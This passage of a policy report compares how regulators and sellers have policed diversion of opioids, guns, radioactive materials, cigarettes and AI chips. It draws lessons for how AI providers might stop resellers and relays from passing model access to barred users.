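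The court was ruling on Masters Pharmaceutical, an Ohio distributor. In October 2008 the DEA began proceedings to revoke Masters' registration. Masters settled and adopted a computer program that held unusual orders for an employee to review. The DEA later revoked the registration anyway, and the court upheld the decision. The two most important findings, as summarised in Justia's *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. DEA* (2017), were that any order the program held was presumptively suspicious and that Masters' employees rarely investigated enough to dispel the suspicion.

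So Masters had a working detection system but still didn't police its customers. A cloud platform that did the same could truthfully tell a provider that it monitors for diversion. The provider would learn more by asking how many customers the platform had held for review, how many of those it had let through, and what its staff had checked before doing so.

### McKesson's two settlements

McKesson, the largest US drug distributor, paid $13.25 million in 2008 over alleged failures to report suspicious orders. In January 2017 it agreed to pay $150 million over similar allegations, according to Bangor Daily News' *Largest US drug distributor to pay $150 million in opioid settlement* (2017).

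McKesson had designed a compliance programme after the 2008 settlement but, according to the DEA (2017), didn't fully follow it. From May 2008 to April 2013, its distribution centre in Methuen, Massachusetts, processed thousands of orders for oxycodone and hydrocodone that were more than ten times the size of an average pharmacy order, and McKesson reported none of them as suspicious. In Colorado, it processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled substances over about five years and reported 16 as suspicious, according to the Justice Department's *McKesson Agrees to Pay Record $150 Million Settlement*.

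Because McKesson settled, no court examined its motives. It accepted that it had failed to report certain orders, but it might have been disorganised rather than greedy. Still, its incentives fit the allegations well. The two penalties total about $163 million over nine years, or $18 million a year, while McKesson made more than $2 billion in profit in its last full financial year before the second settlement. A company that treated such fines as a running cost would have had little reason to turn away big customers. The programme McKesson designed after the first fine also shows how little a regulator can infer from written procedures.

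The 2017 settlement also required McKesson to suspend sales of controlled substances from four distribution centres. The DEA registers each warehouse separately, so it could suspend four without cutting off every hospital that McKesson supplied. Masters was far smaller and lost its registration altogether. The difference is probably due more to how much the country depended on McKesson than to which company behaved worse.

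### What changed when distributors could see each other's orders

A pharmacy could hide how much it was buying by splitting its orders among distributors. If it bought 10,000 tablets a month from each of four distributors, each one saw an ordinary customer, though the pharmacy was receiving 40,000. The DEA had the sales reports it needed to calculate the total, but for most of the opioid crisis the distributors couldn't see one another's figures.

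The SUPPORT Act of 2018 required the DEA to tell distributors how many suppliers each pharmacy used and the total quantity of opioids it received. In 2022 McKesson and its two main rivals, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, finalised a settlement of up to $21 billion with most US states and thousands of local governments, without admitting wrongdoing. The payments average about $390 million a year for each company over 18 years, far more than McKesson's earlier fines. The companies also agreed to fund an independent clearinghouse that combines their data, to stop suspicious opioid orders, and to keep sales staff out of decisions about which orders are suspicious.

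The shared data closed a gap and took away one of the distributors' excuses. Its effect on diversion is much harder to measure. Opioid prescribing in the United States had been falling since about 2012, and by 2022 illegally made fentanyl had replaced much of the diverted supply, so anyone who simply compared the years before and after would credit the clearinghouse with changes it didn't cause. Stricter monitoring can also cut off supplies to pharmacies with legitimate patients.

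The DEA's own record is a further reason for caution, because the agency held the combined sales data while distributors were shipping the orders it later complained about. Combining the data made the pattern visible, but no distributor had to act on it, and the agency often acted years late.

AI companies have the same problem when customers split their use between providers. If a laboratory sends a third of its queries to each of three companies, each company sees only a third of the campaign. But quantity is a better guide to diversion with pills than with model access, because a town of 3,000 people can use only so many painkillers, while a software firm's use of a model can legitimately grow tenfold in a month.

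### Gun dealers and undercover stings

A US gun dealer must hold a federal licence, run a background check on each buyer and keep a record of each sale. A dealer may not knowingly sell to a straw buyer, someone who buys a gun for another person who wants to stay off the record. Straw buyers usually pass the background check, so the dealer's judgement is often the only obstacle.

A firearms dealer earns as much from a straw purchase as from a lawful one and faces little risk from inspections. *Firearm availability and police shootings of citizens* cites estimates that the federal firearms agency, ATF, audits 12–40% of dealers in any five-year period. At that rate, the average dealer would be audited once every 12 to 42 years. Most dealers found to have broken the rules keep their licences.

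In 1998 Chicago police officers posed as gang members, motorcycle outlaws and soldiers of fortune and bought guns from a dozen suburban shops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chicago Sues Gun Makers and Sellers*. The officers made it clear that they would use the guns to settle scores in Chicago, and the shops sold to them anyway. The city announced the results and sued dealers and gun makers. Federal agents investigated the dealers, and prosecutors charged several of them. Detroit and Gary, Indiana, later ran stings and filed lawsuits too.

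Daniel Webster of Johns Hopkins University led a study of all three cities, *Effects of undercover police stings of gun dealers* (2006). The researchers counted guns that police recovered in crimes within a year of retail sale, since a gun recovered that soon has probably been diverted. They compared the trends before and after each city's stings, and did the same for cities that had run no stings. This design, an interrupted time series with comparison cities, guards against mistaking a national decline for an effect of the stings.

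In Chicago, the number of new crime guns fell abruptly by 46.4% (95% confidence interval 30.5% to 58.6%). The number fell gradually in Detroit, and the researchers say the stings may have contributed. Gary had no significant change. No change in the comparison cities coincided with the Chicago and Detroit stings.

The Chicago result doesn't depend much on the statistical model. In an earlier conference paper, Webster (2003) reported that recently sold crime guns fell from 1,107 a year to 601, also a 46% drop. A later Johns Hopkins report gives a 62% drop for guns from Illinois dealers alone. The larger figure makes sense because the police had tested shops in Illinois, and dealers in other states had less reason to worry.

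It is much less clear which part of Chicago's campaign worked. The stings, lawsuit, prosecutions and publicity came close together, so the study can't separate their effects. Dealers might have become careful because they feared undercover police or bankruptcy, or because their suppliers and neighbours had read the news coverage. This matters for AI companies, which can easily make test purchases but can't prosecute anybody.

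Gary's null result is hard to interpret too. The city had about 100,000 people, compared with nearly three million in Chicago, so it had fewer new crime guns to count and a real effect would have been easier to miss. Dealers there may also have been right to expect little from the lawsuit. It was still in court a quarter of a century later, in 2024, when Indiana passed a law that Capital B said might finally end it.

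Chicago had more success in a later case, filed in 2021 against Westforth Sports, an Indiana dealer it accused of selling hundreds of guns to straw buyers. In May 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the dealer's argument that it couldn't be sued in Illinois. By then the shop had announced that it would close, according to Everytown Law's *Chicago Sues Westforth Sports for Selling Hundreds of Guns to Straw Purchasers*. Everytown Law represents the city, so it isn't a neutral source on why the shop closed.

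### The Milwaukee gun shop

Milwaukee is an unusually clear case because one shop sold more than half of the guns that police recovered from criminals soon after retail sale. On 10 May 1999 the shop stopped selling the small, cheap handguns that criminals favoured, but kept selling other guns. In *Effects of a Gun Dealer's Change in Sales Practices*, Webster, Vernick and Bulzacchelli (2006) compared the numbers before and after the change, again using other cities as a check.

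| City | What changed | Outcome among guns recovered soon after sale |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | Stings, lawsuit, prosecutions and publicity | Down 46.4% |
| Detroit | Stings and lawsuit | Gradual fall, cause uncertain |
| Gary | Stings and lawsuit | No significant change |
| Milwaukee | One shop stopped selling cheap handguns | Cheap handguns down 96%, this shop's guns down 73%, all guns down 44% |

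The Milwaukee figures give a rough test of whether buyers switched to other dealers. If the shop had supplied 60% of these guns and then supplied 73% fewer, the city's total would fall by 44%, provided no other dealer made up the difference. The total did fall by 44%. The 60% figure is uncertain, but a large shift to other shops would have left the total much higher. Some buyers may have turned to older guns, theft or private sellers, which the study's main measure doesn't capture.

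One shop's decision can't show how other shops would respond, and something else happening in Milwaukee at the same time may have contributed to the effect. But the effect is large enough that coincidence is unlikely to explain all of it.

The case also depends on how concentrated crime gun sales were among dealers. Webster's 2003 paper reports that about 1% of dealers sell most crime guns, but *Trends and Sources of Crime Guns in California* reports that the concentration shrinks after accounting for how many guns each dealer sells. A shop with fifty times the average sales will sell many future crime guns even if it is scrupulous. An investigator who ranks shops only by number of crime guns will therefore pick out some that are just large.

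Regular oversight may help, in addition to occasional stings. Webster, Vernick and Bulzacchelli (2009), in *Effects of State-Level Firearm Seller Accountability Policies on Firearm Trafficking*, compared 54 US cities at one point in time and found less in-state gun trafficking where regulation and oversight of dealers were comprehensive. However, the states with strict rules may have differed in other ways, such as local gun ownership, which was also linked to trafficking.

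Gun diversion is easier to study because guns have serial numbers. When police recover a gun, they can often trace it to the shop that sold it and find out when it was sold. Harmful code found on a hospital's computers has no serial number linking it to an AI account. A provider can learn which reseller an account came from, but only after detecting the account some other way.

### Fake companies and radioactive materials

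Hospitals, factories and laboratories use radioactive materials to treat cancer, sterilise instruments and take measurements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses these users, or lets a state do so. The International Atomic Energy Agency ranks quantities of material from category 1, the most dangerous, to category 5. The main fear is a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to spread radioactive material.

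With radioactive materials, vendors are the licensees who do the policing. They may sell only to a customer whose licence covers the material. For categories 1 and 2 they must verify the licence with the regulator, but for category 3 they may rely on the document the customer shows them. A vendor doesn't want to arm a terrorist, but it wants the sale and has little reason to doubt a licence that looks genuine.

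The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has tested these controls three times by posing as a customer.

| Reported in | What GAO used | Which check failed |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Two fake businesses and an altered licence | The NRC licensed a business that didn't exist, and suppliers didn't confirm the altered licence |
| 2016 | Three fake companies | One regulator accepted the applicant's assurances, and no system added up its orders |
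| 2022 | Fake companies and forged licences | Vendors didn't have to confirm the licences with a regulator |

In the 2007 test, one of the fake businesses got a real NRC licence for a category 4 quantity of radioactive material (Woodward 2017, *Discussion of GAO Report on NRC's Materials Licensing Program*). GAO then altered the licence, and suppliers promised to sell it more than the NRC had approved. GAO had also applied to a state regulator, but withdrew when the state said it would inspect the site. The NRC afterwards began visiting unfamiliar applicants.

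For the 2016 report, GAO rented sites and applied for category 3 licences, but did not try to make the sites look like working businesses. Regulators refused two applications and granted the third. In that case, the official took GAO's word about key aspects of the business, according to Exchange Monitor's *GAO Uncovers Lax NRC Security Measures*. GAO then found that it could place category 3 orders with more than one vendor that together would have added up to a category 2 quantity. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) concludes that the NRC and the states had made several improvements since 2007 but had left out some measures for dangerous quantities.

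Two refusals out of three are encouraging but don't measure how often the check fails. Even if the three applications had been a random sample, one approval would be compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. GAO's tests do show that a determined applicant could get through the check, and at which step this could happen.

GAO used forged licences in its 2022 test, so the test didn't depend on a regulator's mistake. *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes how two vendors accepted the forgeries, invoiced GAO, took payment and sold it category 3 quantities of radioactive material. The investigators refused the deliveries so that the material would be returned safely, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC and GAO seem to clash on urgency of “dirty bomb” danger*. As in the previous test, a buyer could have combined several category 3 purchases into a category 2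 quantity and avoided the stricter controls on large orders.

### Why the NRC left a known weakness in place

After GAO told the NRC about the second test in October 2015, the NRC wrote to the 37 states that issue licences, ran extra training on visits to applicants, and set up working groups with the states. But NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* maintained that its licensing rules were still adequate for the risks. These steps concerned how officials assessed applicants, so they would not have stopped the 2022 purchases, for which nobody applied for a licence.

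GAO then asked the NRC to immediately require vendors to verify category 3 licences, and to make licences harder to forge. The NRC instead proposed a new rule, and GAO warned that the weakness would remain until the rule took effect, according to World Nuclear News' *US investigation highlights risks from licence fraud*. The rule never took effect because the commissioners voted not to proceed with the draft. By June 2024 nearly all the related work had stopped, according to GAO's second report titled *Preventing a Dirty Bomb*. The NRC hadn't carried out 11 of the 18 recommendations GAO had made since 2012, and GAO asked Congress to consider requiring central tracking and stronger verification.

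The two agencies disagree mainly about which harms to count. A dirty bomb might kill few people through radiation but force a city to evacuate and decontaminate a large area. GAO wants the NRC's rules to account for these social and economic effects. If the NRC looks mostly at deaths and injuries from radiation, category 3 material can seem too minor to justify another rule. GAO has the better argument, since verification needs little more than contact with the regulator and the cost of contaminating a city centre could be enormous. Still, nobody is known to have set off a dirty bomb, so the benefit of verification is hard to estimate.

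Forged licences are a smaller problem for AI models. An outsider can't get access with a fake Daybreak approval, because OpenAI's server checks the company's own list of approved users. Forgery becomes possible when a provider relies on a document that someone else issued. Under Wybitul's proposal, for example, a user would need a biosafety certificate before a model answered certain questions about viruses. A provider could avoid repeating the vendors' mistake by checking the certificate with the issuing body instead of accepting a scan.

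### Rules a provider could borrow

A provider can enforce a suspicious-order rule more easily than the DEA can. It could require its distributors to hold any request for more access, such as a higher usage limit, that is out of line with the customer's history. The distributor would have to report the request and establish a legitimate reason before approving it. Holding every unusual prompt would make the model useless for honest customers, but they could tolerate a day's wait for a much higher limit. The provider could then sample the approvals and ask what the distributor had checked, since checking was the step Masters neglected.

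The provider could also compare distributors by the share of their accounts that turn out to be diverted. Suppose one reseller has 10,000 customers, of whom 100 prove to be relays, and another has 500 customers, of whom 50 do. The larger reseller has twice as many relays, but its rate is 1% against 10%, so the provider should look at the smaller one first. Comparing rates avoids singling out a reseller, or a gun shop, just because it is large. The comparison is fair only if the provider searches equally hard among both resellers' customers.

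Stings suit authorised resellers better than anonymous relays. In Chicago's stings, undercover officers lied about who they were but said openly that they wanted the guns for crime. A provider's investigator could likewise tell a reseller that the access was for resale in a barred country. A reseller that agreed would have no plausible excuse, and the provider could end its contract without proving who its other customers were. A sting on a relay that already breaks the rules would only show the relay that one of its customers was dishonest.

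Applications need a different test. A provider could pay an outside group to apply for gated access with invented companies, much as GAO did, and to record which check stopped each one. The provider should repeat the test after every change, because when the NRC improved its visits, the vendors' check remained as weak as before. The reviewers mustn't know which applications are tests. If the group submits only a few applications, the provider should use the results to fix particular steps and not publish a pass rate.

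None of these tests would reveal customers who split their orders between companies, which was a weakness with both opioids and category 3 material. If providers and cloud platforms pool their evidence to find such customers, somebody has to be responsible for acting on it, or it may go unused for years, as the DEA's sales reports did.

The suspension of individual McKesson warehouses is a better model for penalties than a small fine or the end of the whole relationship. Anthropic could, for example, stop Amazon from signing up new Claude customers in one region until Amazon had rechecked the existing ones. It could do this within days, whereas McKesson paid in 2017 for orders it had filled as early as 2008.

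The falls of 46% in Chicago and 44% in Milwaukee are poor forecasts for model access, because the effect of acting against a seller depends largely on how easily buyers can find another. A relay's customers can switch within hours, so removing one relay will probably achieve far less than reforming the Milwaukee shop did. Removing a reseller that supplies many relays with wholesale access could come closer to the Milwaukee result, because a replacement reseller would need a contract with the provider.

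## What do cigarettes, branded goods and AI chips show about cross-border resale?

Smuggling is profitable when a good costs much more across a border or cannot legally be sold there. Cigarettes are the classic example of a price gap. In 2020 an average pack cost €3.57 in Lithuania and €12.06 in Ireland, according to *Estimating the Size of Illicit Tobacco Market in Lithuania*. US law restricts the sale of the strongest AI chips to China, where smuggled chips can fetch 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, based on figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

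When price gaps are this wide, smugglers can lose many shipments and still make money. Suppose a smuggler buys cigarettes at the full Lithuanian price and sells them in Ireland for about €6 a pack, half the Irish price. Not counting transport and bribes, the smuggler would lose money only if customs seized more than about 41% of the packs. A chip smuggler who sells at twice the purchase price could lose almost half of all shipments and still break even.

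Two governments can narrow the gap between their cigarette prices by bringing their taxes closer together. An AI provider that refuses to sell in China can't adjust prices this way, and relays there already undercut its official price. It has to control the supply instead, as the European Union tried to do with cigarettes.

### Making manufacturers pay for seizures

In the 1990s smugglers brought large quantities of the big manufacturers' genuine cigarettes into the EU. The companies made their profit when they sold to a trader, wherever the cigarettes went next. In 2000 the EU sued Philip Morris and others in New York, accusing them of running the smuggling. The court dismissed the smuggling claims in 2002 because US courts don't have to enforce another country's taxes. The EU lost an appeal, and in July 2004 it and ten member states settled with Philip Morris International (PMI). Similar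 agreements followed with Japan Tobacco International in 2007 and with British American Tobacco and Imperial Tobacco in 2010. Together the four companies made more than 80% of the cigarettes sold legally in the EU.

According to the European Commission's *Technical Assessment of the Experiences with Applying the Anti-Contraband and Anti-Counterfeit Agreement* (2016), Philip Morris International (PMI) promised to sell only to vetted customers, and only as much as smokers in the intended market were likely to buy. It also promised to restrict how customers could pay, to hinder money laundering, and to put a scannable code on every master case, a box of 10,000 cigarettes. When customs seized its products, PMI would say which factory had made them, who had first bought them and where they were supposed to go.

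Whenever a member state seized at least 50,000 genuine PMI cigarettes at once, PMI also had to pay an amount equal to the taxes and duties on them, and nobody had to prove that it was at fault. If seizures in one year passed a baseline, PMI would owe a further four times that amount. Separately, it agreed to pay about $1 billion over 12 years, but this larger sum was fixed in advance, so it gave PMI no reason to watch its customers.

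The seizure payments gave PMI a reason to keep its cigarettes from smugglers, though possibly not a strong enough one. The Commission says a payment was usually several times PMI's profit on the cigarettes. But PMI paid only for what customs caught, and the Commission thinks customs intercept less than 10% of illicit cigarettes. The EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, puts the tax on a container of 10 million cigarettes at about €2 million, or 20 cents each, which PMI paid on those seized. If, hypothetically, PMI earned 4 cents per cigarette and customs caught one in ten, the expected payment was 2 cents, so selling to a smuggler would still have been profitable. Above the baseline for seizures, PMI would have paid five times the tax in total. That would have raised the expected payment to 10 cents and made the sale unprofitable, but seizures never reached the baseline.

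### What happened to the seizures

Seizures of genuine PMI cigarettes fell by about 84% between 2006 and 2014, on the figures that member states reported under the agreement.

| | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine PMI cigarettes seized (millions) | 116 | 99 | 77 | 123 | 60 | 27 | 23 | 18 | 19 |

Weaker customs enforcement can't explain a fall this large, since total cigarette seizures in the EU fell by only about 30% over roughly the same period. But seizures of PMI cigarettes were higher in 2009, five years into the agreement, than in 2006, and then dropped by 78% in two years. PMI introduced its tracking gradually, which might explain the delay, but smugglers may also have changed their methods.

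The market research firm Euromonitor estimated that the illicit market as a whole grew slightly over five years, from 64 billion to 66 billion cigarettes, while legal sales declined. Smugglers had moved to "cheap whites", little-known brands whose makers weren't covered by the agreements. These brands mostly come from factories outside the EU and have no legal distribution network inside it. In 2013 they made up eight of the ten most-seized brands.

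Joossens, Gilmore and colleagues (2015), in *Assessment of the European Union's illicit trade agreements*, argued that the agreements had mainly served the tobacco companies. Their first complaint was that the companies paid only about €8.3 million a year for seizures, or 0.08% of the roughly €10 billion a year that governments lost to illicit cigarettes. The comparison is a little unfair, because most of those losses came from cigarettes the four companies hadn't made. But in Philip Morris International's own data, its genuine brands made up 21% of illicit cigarettes in 2011, and the four companies' combined payments were still only 0.4% of 21% of the losses.

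They also pointed out that the 50,000-cigarette threshold had become easy to avoid. By 2011 the average seizure in Poland was about 5,200 cigarettes. A smuggler who moved the same number of cigarettes in car boots instead of containers would no longer appear in the table above. The Commission replied that small consignments added up to little compared with large ones, but admitted that its data on small consignments were limited. British American Tobacco accepted a lower threshold of 7,500 in 2014, which was still above Poland's 2011 average.

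The most serious complaint was that the manufacturer, which owed nothing for counterfeits, was the first to examine seized cigarettes and decide whether they were genuine. PMI classified 92% of the seized cigarettes carrying its brands in 2011 as counterfeit, while a study it had commissioned put the counterfeit share among illicit PMI cigarettes that people smoked at 16%. The gap may arise because large shipments contain more fakes. One large member state checked 124 of the manufacturers' decisions and found no errors. If the companies had misreported even a tenth of their cases, a random sample of that size would almost certainly have included some. The Commission doesn't say how that country chose its sample, so the check makes widespread misreporting unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

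The Commission accepts that it can't prove the agreement caused the fall, but considers it plausible that tighter control by PMI, together with pressure from customs, pushed smugglers towards other brands. That seems the best reading of the evidence, and it fits much of what the critics found, since they were judging the effect on smuggling as a whole. The four companies signed in three different years, so a better test could in principle have compared each company's seizures before and after its own agreement, as the gun studies did with cities. But there was no independent public data on the brands and origins of illicit cigarettes.

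OLAF also had only two full-time staff to supervise all four agreements, while PMI's factories and distribution channels covered more than 100 countries. In July 2016 the Commission told PMI that it wouldn't extend the agreement (Agence Europe's *Commission confirms end of agreement with Philip Morris* (2016)). By then the Commission preferred an EU law requiring every manufacturer to track individual packs from 2019.

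### Why manufacturers tolerate some grey-market sales

Makers of branded goods often give each distributor an exclusive territory, and some distributors secretly sell outside it. The goods are genuine and the sale may be legal, so this is a grey market rather than a black one. Manufacturers still object because a distributor that spends on showrooms or training can lose its customers to an outsider that spends nothing on either.

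Dutta, Bergen and John (1994), in *The Governance of Exclusive Territories When Dealers can Bootleg*, showed in a theoretical analysis that a manufacturer should generally tolerate some bootleg sales rather than drop every distributor it catches. No contract is fully enforceable, so the arrangement lasts only while both sides prefer to continue it, and they argue that this requires some tolerance. The right amount depends on how important the distributor's services are, how much margin the distributor gives up on secret sales, and what distributors believe about the manufacturer.

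For example, suppose a distributor brings the manufacturer $1 million of profit a year, and its sales outside its territory cost the manufacturer $50,000. Dropping the distributor would mean giving up $1 million to save $50,000. The distributor knows this, so it won't believe a threat to drop it over small violations. It would probably believe the threat if those sales cost the manufacturer $1 million.

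Bergen, Heide and Dutta (1998), in *Managing gray markets through tolerance of violations*, noted that industry observers usually recommended either terminating all violators or giving up the territories. Tolerating violations is a middle course between these extremes.

Manufacturers that enforce against grey-market sales tend to use harsher penalties. In *How does enforcement deter gray market incidence?*, Antia, Bergen and colleagues (2006) tested whether such penalties deter these sales, using a survey of manufacturers and a separate experiment. Severity had no effect by itself. Enforcement deterred grey-market sales only when manufacturers combined severity with certainty of punishment, speed, or both.

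A simple example shows why the result is plausible. Suppose a distributor earns $20,000 a month from secret sales, and the manufacturer has a 50% chance of eventually fining it $500,000, which makes the expected fine $250,000. The distributor can expect to lose money if the manufacturer acts after three months, when the sales have earned $60,000, but to profit if the manufacturer takes two years, when they have earned $480,000. A harsh fine also deters little if the manufacturer rarely imposes it.

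The survey's weakness is that a manufacturer may not know how much its distributors sell on the side. An experiment can vary each kind of enforcement separately, but people may behave differently when their own business is at stake. The finding is more credible because both methods supported it.

This is a reason for AI providers to act quickly against authorised resellers before making contract penalties harsher. The argument for tolerance applies less well to AI access. A provider might reasonably keep a good reseller that has let in a few relays selling ordinary models, provided the reseller removes those relays. For gated models, tolerating resellers' lapses is as poor a policy as tolerating users who share accounts.

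### How restricted chips reach China

The US has required licences to send advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers therefore have a company in a permitted country buy the chips, usually inside servers, and say the chips will stay there. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy says that a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or a similar country typically relabels the chips, sends them on to China and then vanishes. Selling the chips inside China isn't illegal. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, lists purchases by universities among the routes still in use.

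The largest prosecution involves about $2.5 billion of servers that a company in Southeast Asia bought in 2024 and 2025. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the manufacturer, widely believed to be Super Micro, with conspiring to divert the servers to China. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, workers repacked the servers in unmarked boxes, and at least $510 million worth went to China over a few weeks in 2025.

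One of the three, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026. According to the indictment, he helped fool a Commerce Department inspector who had come to see servers that were already in China (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). He and another broker filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto them. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The third defendant is a fugitive. Super Micro isn't a defendant and has cut ties with all three.

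The other big case is still under investigation. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Some or all of the remaining 50,000 may have gone to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months on the case until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. In November 2026 it put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List. Megaspeed maintains that it complies with export law.

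### How many chips

The most detailed estimate, by the research organisation Epoch AI, is that chips with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

| Estimate | What it covers | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
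| ChinaTalk | Total through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Total through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates support each other less than they appear to because they aren't independent. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, published the first. ChinaTalk's analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method.

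Epoch AI blended two estimates of chip smuggling. For the first, it added up the alleged cases of diversion, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell, which gave 700,000.

Super Micro and Megaspeed make up almost 90% of the alleged cases, so the first method depends heavily on two investigations that no court has resolved. It depends even more on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI's central assumption puts at about 25%. The researchers based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips. They think the rate could be anywhere from 10% to 80%, and that range alone changes the estimate by a factor of eight.

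Trade statistics offer an independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smugglers have a strong reason to hide shipments from the Malaysian authorities and much less reason to hide them from the Chinese ones. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Customs figures can disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap makes it hard to believe that smuggling is trivial. Nvidia has said that the diversion found by authorities and the media is "insignificant".

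### Checking where a chip is

One way to catch diverted chips is to time their replies to a server in a known place. The server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 5 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 500 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could use this to confirm that a chip was in southern Malaysia. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

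A smuggler can delay a chip's response but can't make it travel faster, so a fast response proves that the chip is near. A slow response doesn't prove that it is far away, since network congestion also causes delays. A chip that isn't connected to the internet won't respond at all, which is a reason to visit the site. Dummy servers with borrowed labels would have failed this test, although they could pass an inspector's count.

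The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a check of this kind on advanced chips sent abroad. The semiconductor industry's association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Congressman Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply but never put that in writing (Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026)). Nvidia hasn't confirmed this.

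Nvidia publicly changed its position at the end of November, shortly before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify in Congress. Huang had resigned that month after reports about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. Nvidia said it would inspect customers' sites after delivery and require some overseas cloud companies to run Fleet Intelligence, software that checks which chips they have and where. The software covered more than 100,000 chips at the time, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is a very small part of the worldwide stock, which Epoch AI's figures imply is around 22 million H100-equivalents.

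A chip seller earns as much from a smuggler as from an honest customer, and Nvidia adopted a compulsory check only once Congress was close to imposing one. That timing is what one would expect of a licensee that had gained little from policing before, though it doesn't prove a motive.

In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that this makes the Act much more likely to pass, though it wasn't yet law. The version that a House committee approved in March gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose the method, with periodic audits as one option. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who admits to having no legal training,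 objects that audits need to be unannounced or the customer can prepare for them, as the warehouse of dummies suggests.

### Goods that can't come back

Location checks would show where a smuggled chip is but wouldn't switch it off, and the US can't collect it from a data centre in China. The buyer can go on using it for years, so enforcement depends almost entirely on stopping the shipment. A provider that finds a diverted account can close it at once, so late detection is much more useful for accounts than for chips. If a provider finds 10% of the remaining diverted accounts each month, it will have closed about 72% of the original ones within a year. Investigators who traced smuggled chips at the same rate would locate the same share, but the buyers would still have all of them.

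That advantage matters most where access is hard to replace. A relay can buy another ordinary account for a few dollars, while a smuggler who loses a server loses hundreds of thousands of dollars. Chips are also easier to count because they have serial numbers and the customs services on both sides of a border may record them, whereas there are no import statistics for prompts.

Foster plans to propose next year that advanced chips should run only with a licence, which each chip would have to verify before connecting. If that worked, a smuggled chip would be unusable, much like a closed account.

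### Could AI distributors pay for each diversion?

A provider could copy the tobacco payments by charging a distributor, such as a cloud platform or reseller, a fixed amount for each diverted account that the provider traces to one of the distributor's customers. As with cigarettes, nobody would have to prove that the distributor knew about the diversion. Unlike a deposit, the charge wouldn't tie up money in advance.

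The charge has to reflect how many diversions go undetected. Suppose a reseller earns $500 in commission on a typical relay account before the provider closes it, and the provider traces one such account in four. The charge must then exceed $2,000, or the reseller still profits on average from signing up relays and paying when caught. PMI's payments may have been too small for this reason, even though each was several times its profit.

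A minimum size like the 50,000-cigarette threshold would be a mistake, because relays already spread their traffic over many accounts. The charge could instead rise with how much each diverted account used. A higher rate for resellers with an unusually large share of diverted accounts also makes sense, as long as the provider sets the trigger low enough that a bad reseller might reach it. By contrast, the EU raised PMI's baseline to 450 million cigarettes, more than three times the number of genuine cigarettes seized in any year from 2006 to 2014.

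Customs officers could seize cigarettes without PMI's help, but a provider that sells through a cloud platform may need the platform's payment records to find relays. If the provider charges the platform for every relay found, the platform has a reason not to help. Test purchases would partly solve this because they rely on the provider's own logs. The provider could also waive the charge when a distributor finds and reports a relay account first.

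Deciding which accounts count as diverted would also be difficult. A distributor can't do much about a customer whose key is stolen, so an exemption for stolen keys would be fair. But the distributor would gain by calling every diverted account a theft, just as PMI gained when seized cigarettes were counterfeit. The provider would have the opposite bias, as it would with forfeited deposits. An outside examiner should therefore settle disputes and check a random sample of the undisputed cases.

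Even a well-designed charge would move some of the trade elsewhere. Relays turned away by one distributor could try another that doesn't face the charge, or open accounts with the provider directly, much as cigarette smugglers switched to cheap whites. The provider should judge the scheme by the amount and price of relay access still on sale, as well as by the number of accounts it traces to distributors.

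Under those conditions, the charge is worth trying for ordinary models sold through resellers, where diversions are common enough for the averages to be reliable. It is poorly suited to gated models, because a distributor might see only one leak in several years, and a charge large enough to match the possible harm would drive away most distributors before any leak occurred.

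## What does stricter policing cost, and whom?

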